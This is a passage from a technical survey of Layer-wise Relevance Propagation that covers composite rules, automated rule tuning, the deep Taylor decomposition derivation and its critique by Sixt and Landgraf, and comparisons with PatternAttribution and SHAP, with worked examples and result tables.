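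Using LRP-0 for the upper layer of the small network and the z+ rule for the lower one gives $(1, 1)$. LRP-0 assigns the subtracting neuron a relevance of −1, and the z+ rule passes all of it to $x_1$, the only input that excited that neuron. The composite therefore captures some of the cancellation that is lost when the z+ rule is used in both layers.

Kohlbrenner and colleagues were the first to quantitatively test the practice of using different rules in different layers. Their composites used the epsilon rule or LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional ones. Some versions also used the flat rule at the input, which divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. They measured $\mu$, the share of positive relevance that falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. Because a large box collects a large share under any method, they also computed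 $\mu_w$, which multiplies $\mu$ by the area of the image divided by the area of the box. A heatmap with the same score everywhere has a $\mu_w$ of 1.

They tested CaffeNet on about 10,000 Pascal VOC images, which often show several kinds of object, and VGG-16 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which have one label each.

| Rules | Pascal VOC, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu_w$ | ImageNet, $\mu$ |
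|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$, flat rule at the input | 2.716 | 1.902 | 0.714 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 2$ | 2.475 | 1.797 | 0.693 |
| Composite, $\alpha = 1$ | 2.664 | 1.704 | 0.690 |
| $\alpha = 2$ in all layers | 1.843 | 1.702 | 0.706 |
| $\alpha = 1$ in all layers | 1.486 | 1.609 | 0.699 |
| LRP-0 in all layers | 2.128 | 1.347 | 0.632 |
| Same score everywhere | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.547 |

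On Pascal VOC, every composite clearly beats every uniform rule. The alpha-beta rule does badly there when applied to every layer, because it tends to highlight all the objects in an image, not only the target. The evidence for composites is weaker on ImageNet, where the composite with $\alpha = 1$ ties with the uniform $\alpha = 2$ rule on $\mu_w$ and scores slightly lower on $\mu$. LRP-0 drops from the middle of the table on Pascal VOC to last place on ImageNet. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this drop to gradient shattering in the deeper network, but the dataset changed along with the network, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of depth.

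To check whether the networks relied on the background, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or its surroundings with average pixel values. Covering the object lowered the class score more than covering an equal area of the surroundings. The networks therefore relied mainly on the object. This makes the measure informative about large differences between rules, though it is unreliable for differences of one or two percentage points.

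On some networks, other rules work better than the recommended composite. Samek and colleagues report that the epsilon rule worked well on a convolutional network for text. On a network that answers questions about pictures of geometric shapes, the z+ rule in the hidden layers did better than a composite with epsilon. For an unfamiliar ReLU network, they suggest first trying $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$ in every hidden layer, since this leaves nothing to tune.

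Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023), in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, found the same dependence in a different test. They arranged four photographs in a grid and measured how much positive attribution fell on the photograph that showed the class being explained. LRP could outperform every other method they tested, but only with carefully chosen rules and parameters, and the results were sensitive to the network's architecture.

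### Choosing the rules automatically

Because the choice matters, several researchers have tried to make it by searching rather than by judgment. Pahde and colleagues divided the layers of VGG-13 into four groups and tried six values of $\gamma$ from 0 to 10 in each. They tested every combination with and without merged batch normalization, for a total of $2 \cdot 6^4 = 2{,}592$ configurations. They scored the heatmaps for faithfulness, agreement with object boxes, sparseness, stability under small changes to the input, and dependence on the class.

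No configuration was best on every measure. Stability depended mainly on $\gamma$ in the lowest layers, and sensitivity to the class depended mostly on $\gamma$ in the fully connected layers. The results supported the hand-made recommendation in one respect, since high values of $\gamma$ in the lowest layers were better for faithfulness, agreement with boxes and sparseness.

Zhang, Santacruz and colleagues (2025), in *EVO-LRP*, replaced the grid with an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best settings found so far. They tuned a separate parameter for every layer of VGG-16 on 64 images and compared the result with LIME, LRP-0 and other methods on ImageNet. With the alpha-beta rule, sparseness was 0.67, compared with 0.49 for LRP-0 and 0.48 for LIME. Average sensitivity, the amount by which the heatmap changes when the input changes slightly, was 0.27, compared with 1.16 for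 LRP-0 and 0.62 for LIME.

The paper's faithfulness results are unusable as reported. The paper defines faithfulness as the absolute value of a correlation, which cannot exceed 1, but reports averages of 1.46 for the tuned rule and 2.24 for LIME. Even at face value, these averages would put LIME ahead, which contradicts the paper's statement that the tuned rule surpassed the other methods on every measure.

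If a search like this chooses rules because they do well on a deletion test, a good score on that test is also no longer independent evidence that the heatmap is faithful. Sparseness is a particularly risky target, because a heatmap can concentrate on a few pixels other than the ones the network used. For example, before Pahde and colleagues merged DenseNet-121's batch normalization, its heatmaps were slightly sparser but much less faithful.

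*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) proposes another rule, which has no parameters to tune and avoids division by values near zero. In the paper's comparisons with earlier LRP rules, the new rule's highest relevance scores were more concentrated on the object, especially near its edges. It also gave better accuracy when only a small percentage of the most relevant pixels was used.

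## How deep Taylor decomposition derives the propagation rules

Conservation alone does not determine the propagation rule, and Bach and colleagues chose theirs heuristically. In *Explaining nonlinear classification decisions with deep Taylor decomposition* (2017), Montavon, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed a principle for choosing one. They treat each neuron's relevance as a function of the activations below it and approximate that function with a Taylor expansion. The rule then depends on the point around which they expand the function.

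### Expanding a whole network around a root point

A first-order Taylor expansion approximates a function by its value and gradient at a reference point $\tilde x$:

$$f(x) = f(\tilde x) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x} (x_i - \tilde x_i) + r$$

The remainder $r$ collects the higher-order terms. If the reference point is a root point, meaning that $f(\tilde x) = 0$, the first term disappears. If $r$ is also small, the output is approximately a sum with one term per feature. Taylor decomposition uses these terms as relevance scores:

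$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\Big|_{\tilde x} (x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

Montavon and colleagues trace the idea to econometrics, where Oaxaca used a linear version in 1973 to study the wage gap between men and women.

The root point serves as a baseline. A good one removes whatever makes $f$ positive and changes little else. In the preprint of the same paper, Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2015) give the example of a photograph of a building among trees. The ideal root point is the same photograph with the building blurred. The difference $x - \tilde x$ then contains only the building, and the gradient determines how much each of the building's pixels counts.

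In a ReLU network without biases, a root is always easy to find by scaling the input down almost to zero. The output also falls almost to zero, and the input stays in the same linear region, so the remainder vanishes. Since $\tilde x$ is practically zero, expanding the whole network around it gives the scores $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$. This is gradient times input, which is noisy in deep networks. Samek and colleagues add that this root is usually far from the input, which causes spurious negative scores.

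The alternative is to find the nearest root by minimizing $\|\xi - x\|^2$ over all permitted inputs $\xi$ with $f(\xi) = 0$. In the two-input network of the earlier sections, the nearest root to $(2, 1)$ is $(2, 0)$. The gradient there is $(0, 2)$, so the scores are again $(0, 2)$.

For a large network, this search is slow because every step evaluates the network and its gradient. The search is also non-convex in general, so an optimizer may fail to find the nearest root. Even if it succeeds, the nearest root in large image networks often looks identical to the original image. The difference $x - \tilde x$ is then an imperceptible pattern, and multiplying it by a gradient does not reveal the object.

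The remainder $r$ can also be large. Samek and colleagues give the example $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, whose gradient at the origin is zero. An expansion there gives both features a score of zero and leaves the entire output in $r$. Such higher-order terms usually involve several features, so there is no obvious way to divide them among the features.

### Conservative, positive and consistent heatmaps

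Montavon and colleagues consider functions that are never negative, where $f(x) = 0$ means that the object is absent. They define three properties of a heatmapping method:

- It is conservative if the scores sum to the output, $\sum_i R_i(x) = f(x)$, for every input $x$.
- It is positive if no score is ever below zero.
- It is consistent if it is both conservative and positive.

A consistent method must return an empty heatmap when $f(x) = 0$, since non-negative scores that sum to zero are all zero. A method that is only conservative could return large positive and negative scores that cancel. The drawback of requiring non-negative scores, as with the z+ rule, is that no pixel can count as evidence against the class.

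Consistency alone does not make a heatmap a good explanation. Montavon and colleagues point out that giving each of the $d$ pixels the score $f(x)/d$ is consistent, and so is giving the whole output to the first pixel. The definitions can therefore rule out a method, but the reason for preferring one consistent heatmap to another has to come from the Taylor expansion.

### One expansion per neuron

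Deep Taylor decomposition replaces the single difficult expansion with many easy ones. Suppose that the relevance $R_k$ of a neuron is known and depends on the activations $a_j$ of the layer below. Choosing a root point $\tilde a^{(k)}$ for this neuron alone gives the messages

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{\partial R_k}{\partial a_j}\Big|_{\tilde a^{(k)}} \big(a_j - \tilde a_j^{(k)}\big)$$

As in LRP, the messages that reach neuron $j$ add up to its relevance, and the procedure then moves one layer down.

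If $R_k$ behaves like a single ReLU neuron, it is linear wherever it is active, so the Taylor remainder is zero. A short formula then gives the root point without a search. If every local expansion is conservative, the whole decomposition is too, and the same holds for positivity.

### Deriving the rules for one layer

The derivation starts from a small network with a layer of ReLU neurons, called detection neurons, and an output that adds up their activations:

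$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i w_{ik} + b_k\Big), \qquad f(x) = \sum_k a_k, \qquad b_k \le 0$$

This is a detection-pooling network. The condition on the biases ensures that the output is zero when all inputs are zero, so at least one root exists.

The first expansion divides the output among the detection neurons. At a root, the activations must sum to zero, and activations after a ReLU cannot be negative, so the only root is where they are all zero. The derivative of the sum with respect to each activation is 1. Each detection neuron therefore receives its own activation as relevance, $R_k = a_k$.

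The second expansion divides $R_k$ among the inputs. An inactive neuron has no relevance to pass on. For an active neuron there are many roots: all the points where $\sum_i \tilde x_i w_{ik} + b_k = 0$. To select one, start at the input $x$ and move in a straight line until the neuron just switches off. If $v$ is the direction from the root to the input, the root is

$$\tilde x_i = x_i - \frac{v_i}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'k}}\, R_k$$

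On the active side of the root, the derivative of $R_k$ with respect to $x_i$ is $w_{ik}$. Multiplying it by $x_i - \tilde x_i$ gives

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{v_i w_{ik}}{\sum_{i'} v_{i'} w_{i'k}}\, R_k$$

The fractions sum to 1 for any direction that reaches a root, so all rules of this form are conservative. They are also positive if no product $v_i w_{ik}$ is negative. Montavon and colleagues choose $v$ based on which inputs are permitted. A root with negative activations, for example, could not occur after a ReLU.

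**Unrestricted inputs.** If every real number is permitted, the natural choice is the nearest root. The shortest path to it follows the gradient, so $v_i = w_{ik}$, which gives the $w^2$ rule:

$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{w_{ik}^2}{\sum_{i'} w_{i'k}^2}\, R_k$$

The input value $x_i$ does not appear in the fraction. It affects the result only through $R_k$, so even a feature whose value is zero can receive relevance.

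When inputs must be non-negative, as they are after a ReLU, the nearest root may require negative inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition therefore searches for a root by shrinking only the inputs with positive weights, in proportion to their values. The search direction is $v_i = x_i$ where $w_{ik} > 0$ and $v_i = 0$ elsewhere. If these inputs shrink to zero, only negative contributions and a non-positive bias remain, so the neuron is off. The search must therefore reach a root before any input becomes negative. Using this direction gives the z+ rule.

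For pixels with a minimum $l_i \le 0$ and a maximum $h_i \ge 0$, the path leads toward the image that excites the neuron least. Pixels with positive weights move toward their minimum and pixels with negative weights toward their maximum. The direction is $v_i = x_i - l_i$ for positive weights and $v_i = x_i - h_i$ for negative weights, which gives the bounded-input rule $z^B$.

### The derivation on single neurons

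The neuron $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ has relevance 3 at the input $(2, 1)$. Its roots lie on the line $x_1 + x_2 = 0$. The nearest root is $(0.5, -0.5)$, which is 1.5 below the input in each coordinate, so the $w^2$ rule assigns 1.5 to each input. This root is invalid if inputs must be non-negative. The z+ rule instead shrinks both inputs in proportion until they reach the root at $(0, 0)$, and so assigns 2 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$.

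The rules' results differ more for a neuron with a negative weight. The table also includes $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, whose relevance at $(2, 1)$ is 1. For the bounded rule, each input is assumed to range from 0 to 3.

| Rule | Root for $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$ | Scores | Root for $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | (0.5, −0.5) | 1.5, 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5, 0.5 |
| z+ | (0, 0) | 2, 1 | (1, 1) | 1, 0 |
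| Bounded, 0 to 3 | (0, 0) | 2, 1 | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.5, 0.5 |
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 2, 1 | (0, 0) | 2, −1 |
| Gamma, $\gamma = 1$ | (0, 0) | 2, 1 | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.33, −0.33 |

For the subtracting neuron, the z+ rule lowers $x_1$ from 2 to 1 and leaves $x_2$ unchanged, so $x_1$ receives all the relevance. The bounded rule lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$, so both receive relevance.

The same formula also covers rules that are not positive, as the last two rows show. LRP-0 corresponds to $v_i = x_i$, which shrinks all inputs together. The gamma rule also shrinks all inputs, but shrinks the excitatory ones faster by a factor of $1 + \gamma$. Samek and colleagues attribute LRP-0's noisiness in deep networks to its root being at the origin, which is far from the actual input and so brings irrelevant factors into the explanation.

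The epsilon rule has a similar interpretation. Its reference point is a scaled-down copy of the input at which the neuron is still slightly active, and $\varepsilon$ absorbs the relevance left at that point. The alpha-beta rule has no such interpretation except at $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, where it is the z+ rule.

### Relevance models for deep networks

The one-layer derivation works because $R_k = a_k$, so the relevance of a detection neuron is an explicit function of its inputs. In a deeper network, the relevance of a neuron also depends on everything above it. Montavon and colleagues replace it with a relevance model, a simpler function that predicts the relevance from the activations below, so that they can still do the expansion. They propose two models for networks built from several detection-pooling layers.

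The min-max model is trained. It predicts the relevance $R_m$ of a pooled unit $m$ with a small detection-pooling network of its own:

$$\hat R_m = \sum_k \max\Big(0,\ \sum_i x_i v_{ik} + g_k\Big), \qquad g_k = \min\Big(0,\ \sum_l R_l v_{lk} + d_k\Big)$$

Here $R_l$ is the relevance of detection neuron $l$ in the layer above, and the weights $v$ and constants $d_k$ come from minimizing the squared difference between $\hat R_m$ and $R_m$ over the data. The term $g_k$ is a bias, never positive, that keeps a detection neuron of the model switched off when nothing relevant in the upper layer matches that neuron's feature. Because the model has the same form as the one-layer network, the same rules apply. The heatmap is conservative up to the error of the fit.

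Training an extra model for each part of a large network is impractical, so the second model needs no training. Assume that the layer above used the z+ rule. The relevance of the pooled unit can then be written as a product of three factors:

$$R_m = \Big(\sum_k a_k\Big) \cdot c_m \cdot d_m, \qquad c_m = \frac{a_m}{\sum_k a_k}, \qquad d_m = \sum_l \frac{w_{ml}^+ R_l}{\sum_{m'} a_{m'} w_{m'l}^+}$$

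The sums over $k$ cover the detection neurons that feed unit $m$. The first factor has the form of the one-layer network. If we treat $c_m$ and $d_m$ as constants, the earlier derivation applies without change.

Montavon and colleagues argue separately for treating $c_m$ and $d_m$ as constants. The ratio $c_m$ is exactly 1 if the unit sums its inputs. For other kinds of pooling, such as max pooling, scaling all the activations in the pool by the same factor or swapping them does not change $c_m$. They argue that in a large pool, independent changes to individual neurons are roughly equivalent to swaps. The factor $d_m$ depends on the pool most directly through $a_m$, which is only one of many terms in the denominator.

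Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, state the idea without pooling. Suppose that the relevance of a neuron is its activation times a positive constant, $R_k = a_k c_k$. It then equals the output of a "relevance neuron" whose weights and bias are those of the original neuron multiplied by $c_k$. The constant cancels from the z+ fraction, so the rule is the same as in the one-layer case. The relevance one layer down is

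$$R_j = a_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_k w_{jk}^+\, \frac{\max\big(0, \sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k} + b_k\big)}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'} w_{j'k}^+}\, c_k$$

This is again an activation $a_j$ times a positive factor $c_j$. Changing $a_j$ affects $c_j$ only through sums over many neurons, so the dependence is, in their words, "diluted by two nested sums". If $c_j$ is nearly constant, the same step works for the next layer. At the output the constant is exactly 1, so the argument can proceed by induction from the output down to the input. Samek and colleagues later extended the argument to LRP-0, epsilon and gamma.

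In the two-input network, the input $(2, 1)$ gives hidden activations of 3 for the adding neuron and 1 for the other. At the z+ root of the output neuron, the adding neuron's activation is 1, so the two cancel. The adding neuron therefore receives a relevance of 2, which is its activation times $c = 2/3$. The relevance neuron is $\max(0, \tfrac{2}{3} x_1 + \tfrac{2}{3} x_2)$. Its z+ root is $(0, 0)$, which gives the z+ scores found earlier, about 1.33 and 0.67.

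But $c$ is not constant here, since it rises from $2/3$ to 1 if $x_1$ falls from 2 to 1. The dilution argument applies only to large sums, and even then it gives no bound on the error. Sixt and Landgraf (2022), in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*, object that the factor can be constant only if the root lies in the same linear region as the input, which the next section discusses.

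The derivation also requires the network's biases to be zero or negative. In their survey, Montavon and colleagues recommend enforcing this during training and choosing sum pooling over max pooling. If an existing network has positive biases, the 2017 paper treats each one as an extra neuron that can absorb relevance.

Other researchers have used the same approach outside ordinary ReLU layers. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) applies it to support vector machines, which classify an input by comparing it with stored training examples. The relevance of a pair of stored examples is a product of several factors. The method holds all but one of them constant and expands the remaining factor, which is linear. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) traces propagation rules for two transformer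 components to the same principle.

### Smoother explanations

Expanding each neuron separately can also remove abrupt jumps in the scores. In their survey, Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for non-negative inputs as half the sum of $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$. Gradient times input gives $(2, 0)$ at $(2, 1.9)$ and $(0, 2)$ at $(1.9, 2)$, although the inputs and outputs are nearly the same. At these points, the z+ rule gives $(1.05, 0.95)$ and $(0.95, 1.05)$, which are also the Shapley values with a baseline of zero.

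The agreement with Shapley values depends on how the network is wired. Another network could compute the same maximum using the formula $x_2 + \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$. For that network, the z+ rule would give $(0.1, 1.9)$ at the first input and $(0, 2)$ at the second. These scores also change smoothly, but almost all the relevance goes to $x_2$, even where $x_1$ is larger. Smoothness is useful, but it does not show that the scores are faithful.

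### Tests on pairs of handwritten digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the method on 28 × 56 pixel images, each containing two handwritten MNIST digits side by side. They trained the network to output 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise, so all positive examples had about the same amount of relevance to distribute.

The network had two detection-pooling layers. The first pooled 400 detection neurons in groups of four into 100 units, and the second pooled another 400 detection neurons into the single output. Training kept all biases at or below zero.

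They compared four methods. The first, sensitivity analysis, scores each pixel by its squared partial derivative. The second applies Taylor decomposition to the whole network at the nearest point where the output falls below a tenth of its original value. The other two are deep Taylor decomposition with the min-max model and with the training-free model. Both use the z+ rule in the upper layer and the bounded rule for pixels.

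One set of plots compared the sum of the pixel scores with the output for many examples to test conservation. Histograms of the individual scores tested positivity.

| Method | Sum of scores | Negative scores | Appearance of heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | Not a share of the output | None | Uneven, with some relevance on the empty border and the other digit |
| Whole-network Taylor | Well below the output | None | Clean background, but some relevance on the other digit |
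| Deep Taylor, min-max | Close to the output | None | Balanced, with less relevance on the other digit |
| Deep Taylor, training-free | Equal to the output | None | Similar to min-max |

The training-free model was guaranteed a perfect result because its fractions are non-negative and sum to 1, and the network satisfied the conditions of the derivation. A heatmap that spread the output evenly over all pixels would have done equally well on both plots. The similarity between the two relevance models' heatmaps is more informative, because only the training-free model relies on the assumed constants. Montavon and colleagues take this similarity as empirical support for the approximation, but the support is limited because they compared the heatmaps by eye and sum pooling made one of the two constants exact.

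The 2015 preprint includes a simpler test that shows why the permitted inputs matter, using one layer of 400 detection neurons. The $w^2$ rule gave blurred heatmaps that did not line up exactly with the digits. The bounded rule's heatmaps were also blurred, but they were complete and well aligned.

The survey also includes a test that deletes patches of 4 × 4 pixels from the input to a convolutional network for single digits. Deleting the patches chosen by deep Taylor decomposition lowered the score faster than deleting those chosen by sensitivity analysis or gradient times input. Unlike the conservation plots, this test depends on which pixels receive the relevance.

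### Tests on ImageNet networks

The training-free model also works on networks not designed for it. Montavon and colleagues applied it to CaffeNet and GoogleNet without retraining them, using the bounded rule in the first layer and the z+ rule in all others. They skipped normalization layers during the backward pass and summed the scores of each pixel's three color channels.

The heatmaps highlighted the dorsal fin of a shark and the head of a cat, but not the horizontal lines above the cat. In a picture of two frogs, the heatmap showed relevance on both, whereas sensitivity analysis highlighted the left one more strongly. The heatmap was more diffuse for overlapping sheep against a background of the same color. GoogleNet's heatmaps were sharper than CaffeNet's, which Montavon and colleagues attribute partly to CaffeNet's greater reliance on context.

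These judgments cover only a handful of photographs and concern plausibility more than faithfulness. For quantitative evidence, the paper refers to a separate deletion test of related LRP methods. Samek and colleagues' 2016 overview reports that LRP had a clearly higher AOPC than sensitivity analysis in that test on ImageNet photographs. But the LRP heatmaps in the overview use $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, values that deep Taylor decomposition does not justify.

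A supplement to the 2015 preprint compares the derived rules with the older heuristic rules. The derived rules gave similar heatmaps on every network without tuning, while the best settings for the older rules differed from one network to the next. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, for example, the alpha-beta rule's heatmaps were too sparse on GoogleNet and contained much negative relevance on the digits. However, the older rules produced sharper heatmaps and assigned less relevance to irrelevant parts of the image. Montavon and colleagues could not explain this advantage and left it to future work.

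## The assumptions behind the derivation, and those behind LIME and SHAP

The derivation of the LRP rules is sound for a network with one hidden layer. In deeper networks, it also depends on where the root points lie and how they move when the input changes. Sixt and Landgraf analyzed both conditions and concluded that deep Taylor decomposition reduces to a form of gradient times input if the roots are fixed, and can justify any explanation if they are not. LIME and SHAP also make assumptions, some of which resemble those that cause problems for deep Taylor decomposition.

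### Root points must lie in the input's linear region

A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact when the root and the input lie in the same linear region, because the gradient is the same at both. When they lie in different regions, the gradients can differ and the relevance scores can fail to sum to the output. For example, the two-input network $f = \max(0, x_1 + x_2) - \max(0, x_1 - x_2)$ has a root at $(-1, 1)$, and the gradient on the active side of that root is $(1, 1)$. Expanding around this root gives the input $(2, 1)$ the scores $(3, 0)$, which sum to 3, although the output is 2.

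Expanding one neuron at a time does not by itself avoid this problem. A single ReLU neuron has only two linear regions, but the expansion applies to the neuron's relevance, which depends on all the layers above it. Sixt and Landgraf proved, by induction from the top layer down, that the region of admissible roots is never larger than the linear region of the network from that layer upward. The propagation rules compute each root from the weights of a single neuron, so they do not ensure that the root lies inside the admissible region.

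Non-positive biases ensure that the output is zero at the origin, but the origin may still lie in a different linear region from the input being explained. For example, a neuron that computes $\max(0, x - 1)$ outputs zero at $x = 0$, but its gradient there is also zero, so an expansion around the origin assigns no relevance to $x$. The usable root is at $x = 1$, approached from above.

Sixt and Landgraf tested the rules on an untrained network with three ReLU layers of ten neurons each, random weights and non-positive biases. For 1,000 random inputs, they compared the gradient at the input with the gradient at the root points. Equal gradients are necessary but not sufficient for two points to share a linear region. With the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, only 38.7% of root points had the same gradient as the input, whereas the theory requires 100%. For the same rule, 13.85% of root points produced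 exactly the same output as the input, so moving to them removed nothing that needed explaining. LRP-0, the $w^2$ rule and the z+ rule also had matching gradients at fewer than 100% of root points.

Sixt and Landgraf aimed only to give a counterexample, which is enough to refute a general claim. The percentages may not carry over to trained networks. Sixt and Landgraf expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, but they did not measure this.

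### Root points that stay fixed

Suppose that the root points do not move when the input changes slightly. In the layer below the output, the relevance of neuron $j$ is then

$$R_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_j}\,(a_j - \tilde a_j)$$

The derivative and $\tilde a_j$ are both constant within the linear region, so the slope of $R_j$ with respect to $a_j$ is simply $\partial f / \partial a_j$. The next expansion uses this slope, and the chain rule multiplies it by the slopes of the layer below. Repeating this down to the input gives

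$$R_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,(x_i - \tilde x_i)$$

With a root at zero, this is gradient times input. Sixt and Landgraf note that a fixed root for each linear region would even be desirable, since the search would be needed only once per region. Montavon and colleagues wanted explanations more stable than the gradient, but their theory permits the gradient as a special case, including its jumps at the borders between regions.

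The formula uses one root for all the neurons in a layer, whereas deep Taylor decomposition gives each neuron its own. If these separate roots are fixed, then within a linear region $R_i$ equals $x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$ plus a constant that depends on which roots are chosen. The scores therefore still change with the input exactly as gradient times input does.

### Root points that move with the input

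If a root moves with the input, the gradient of the relevance includes an extra term for that movement. The theory does not restrict how fast or in which direction a root moves, as long as it stays in the correct region. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that someone could justify any explanation by choosing suitable roots.

The two-input network shows how this happens. At $(2, 1)$, the activations of the adding and subtracting neurons are $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and the z+ root of the output neuron is $(1, 1)$. The adding neuron receives a relevance of 2 and the subtracting neuron receives none. What the inputs receive depends on how the root would behave at nearby inputs:

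- If the root stays at $(1, 1)$, the adding neuron's relevance is $a_1 - 1 = x_1 + x_2 - 1$. Expanding this around $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{1}{3})$ gives about $(1.33, 0.67)$, the usual z+ scores.
- If the root follows the subtracting neuron's activation, as the z+ rule prescribes, the relevance is $a_1 - a_2 = 2x_2$. Expanding this around $(2, 0)$ gives $(0, 2)$.

Both expansions are exact, and both input roots lie in the correct linear region. The expansions assign the same relevance to each hidden neuron but different relevance to the inputs. With the fixed root, other admissible choices one layer down can give $x_1$ any score below 1.5, and $x_2$ then receives 2 minus that score.

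### The constant factor

In practice, LRP approximates how relevance changes with the input before expanding it. The training-free relevance model writes the relevance as $R_k = a_k c_k$ and treats $c_k$ as constant. In the two-input network, the z+ rule gives the adding neuron a relevance of 2 at both $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 1)$, while its activation rises from 3 to 4, so $c_k$ falls from $2/3$ to $1/2$. Both inputs lie in the same linear region, so keeping the root inside that region does not guarantee that $c_k$ is constant.

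The error is large at $(2, 1)$. A small increase in $x_1$ raises the adding neuron's relevance at a rate of $2/3$ through the higher activation and lowers it at the same rate through the falling factor, so the true slope is zero. The relevance model includes only the first effect, which is why the z+ rule gives $x_1$ a score of 1.33. For $x_2$, the corresponding rates are $2/3$ and $4/3$, so the model omits the larger effect.

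Under LRP-0, the factor equals $\partial f / \partial a_k$ and is exactly constant within a linear region, but LRP-0 only reproduces gradient times input.

*Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) questioned deep Taylor decomposition before Sixt and Landgraf did, calling it an inappropriate foundation for LRP. The paper also proved that including all the higher-order Taylor terms leads to the same rules, so the first-order approximation does not cause LRP's weaknesses.

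### LRP without the derivation

A flaw in the derivation does not make the rules wrong. Bach and colleagues defined LRP through conservation and related constraints before deep Taylor decomposition existed, and researchers can judge any rule by deletion and ground-truth tests. They arrived at the commonly used composites more through such tests and experience with noisy heatmaps than through the theory.

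However, if the rules are defended as heuristics, good results on one network are weak evidence about another, and a user cannot cite the mathematics as a reason to trust a heatmap. Sixt and Landgraf object mainly to citing the theory in this way. They also quote the 2019 overview of LRP, which advises asking the user which kind of explanation is easiest to understand. That is reasonable advice about presentation, but it favors plausibility more than faithfulness to the network.

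Another response is to learn the root points from data. In *Learning how to explain neural networks*, Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017) observe that infinitely many rules fit the theory. They divide a neuron's input into a signal, which determines the output, and a distractor, which the weights cancel out. Choosing a root point amounts to estimating the distractor.

In their example, the signal lies along $(1, 0)$, the distractor lies along $(1, 1)$, and a linear model with weights $(1, -1)$ recovers the signal. If the signal has size 1 and the distractor has size 5, the input is $(6, 5)$ and the output is 1.

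| Method | Root point | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (0, 0) | 6 | −5 |
| $w^2$ rule | (5.5, 5.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Learned root | (5, 5) | 1 | 0 |

LRP-0 includes the distractor in both scores. This is one reason for its noisy heatmaps, since the forward pass cancels distractors but the backward pass does not. The learned root uses the pattern

$$\mathbf{a} = \frac{\text{cov}[\mathbf{x}, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

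which measures how much each input tends to rise when the neuron's output $y$ rises by 1. For ReLU neurons, Kindermans and colleagues estimate separate patterns for inputs that turn the neuron on and inputs that leave it off. The resulting method, PatternAttribution, is an ordinary backward pass in which the product of each weight and its pattern entry replaces the weight.

Kindermans and colleagues tested PatternAttribution on VGG-16, learning the patterns from half of the ImageNet training images. They then replaced up to 100 patches of 9 × 9 pixels, in order of relevance, each with its own average color. The network's confidence fell much faster with PatternAttribution's ordering than with those of LRP-0 and the $w^2$ rule. But learning the roots does not guarantee a better explanation. A simpler version with a single pattern per neuron did worse than LRP-0, even though its patterns had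 captured the signal well in the convolutional layers.

Kindermans and colleagues regard $(1, 0)$ as the correct answer and LRP's answer as an error, but which answer is correct depends on the question. Setting $x_1$ to zero lowers the output by 6, and occlusion and Shapley values with a zero baseline also give $(6, -5)$. With a baseline of $(5, 5)$, Shapley values give $(1, 0)$. The learned root is therefore useful for identifying which parts of the data carry information, and it requires training data.

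Later work uses the theory mostly to generate rules. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) still presents it as the usual derivation of LRP. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* (2025) treats the root point and the handling of the bias as two core design choices, which is closer to Sixt and Landgraf's view. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* again treats factors as locally constant, but it analyzes this approximation and finds it especially accurate when one pair of stored examples dominates the prediction. None of these changes removes the freedom to choose the root, so *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) asks users to justify the rule they choose for each layer.

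### What LIME and SHAP assume

Perturbation-based methods such as LIME and SHAP need a baseline instead of root points, so the user has to decide what replaces a missing feature. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes LRP as having an implicit baseline, so the difference is partly that LRP's baseline is less visible. An LRP user makes a similar decision when selecting a rule.

SHAP also has to handle features that depend on each other, because its definition averages the output over possible values of the missing features, given the features that are present. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that the practical approximations assume independent features and a linear model. If the features are independent, the missing values can be drawn without regard to the ones present. Linearity then makes it possible to fill in their averages once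 instead of averaging many outputs.

Suppose that a model outputs $x_2$ and ignores $x_1$, but in the data the two features are always equal: both are 1 or both are −1, equally often. For the input $(1, 1)$, the two versions of SHAP give different answers:

| Treatment of missing features | Output knowing only $x_1$ | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Values that occur together with the known feature | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
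| Values drawn independently | 0 | 0, 1 |

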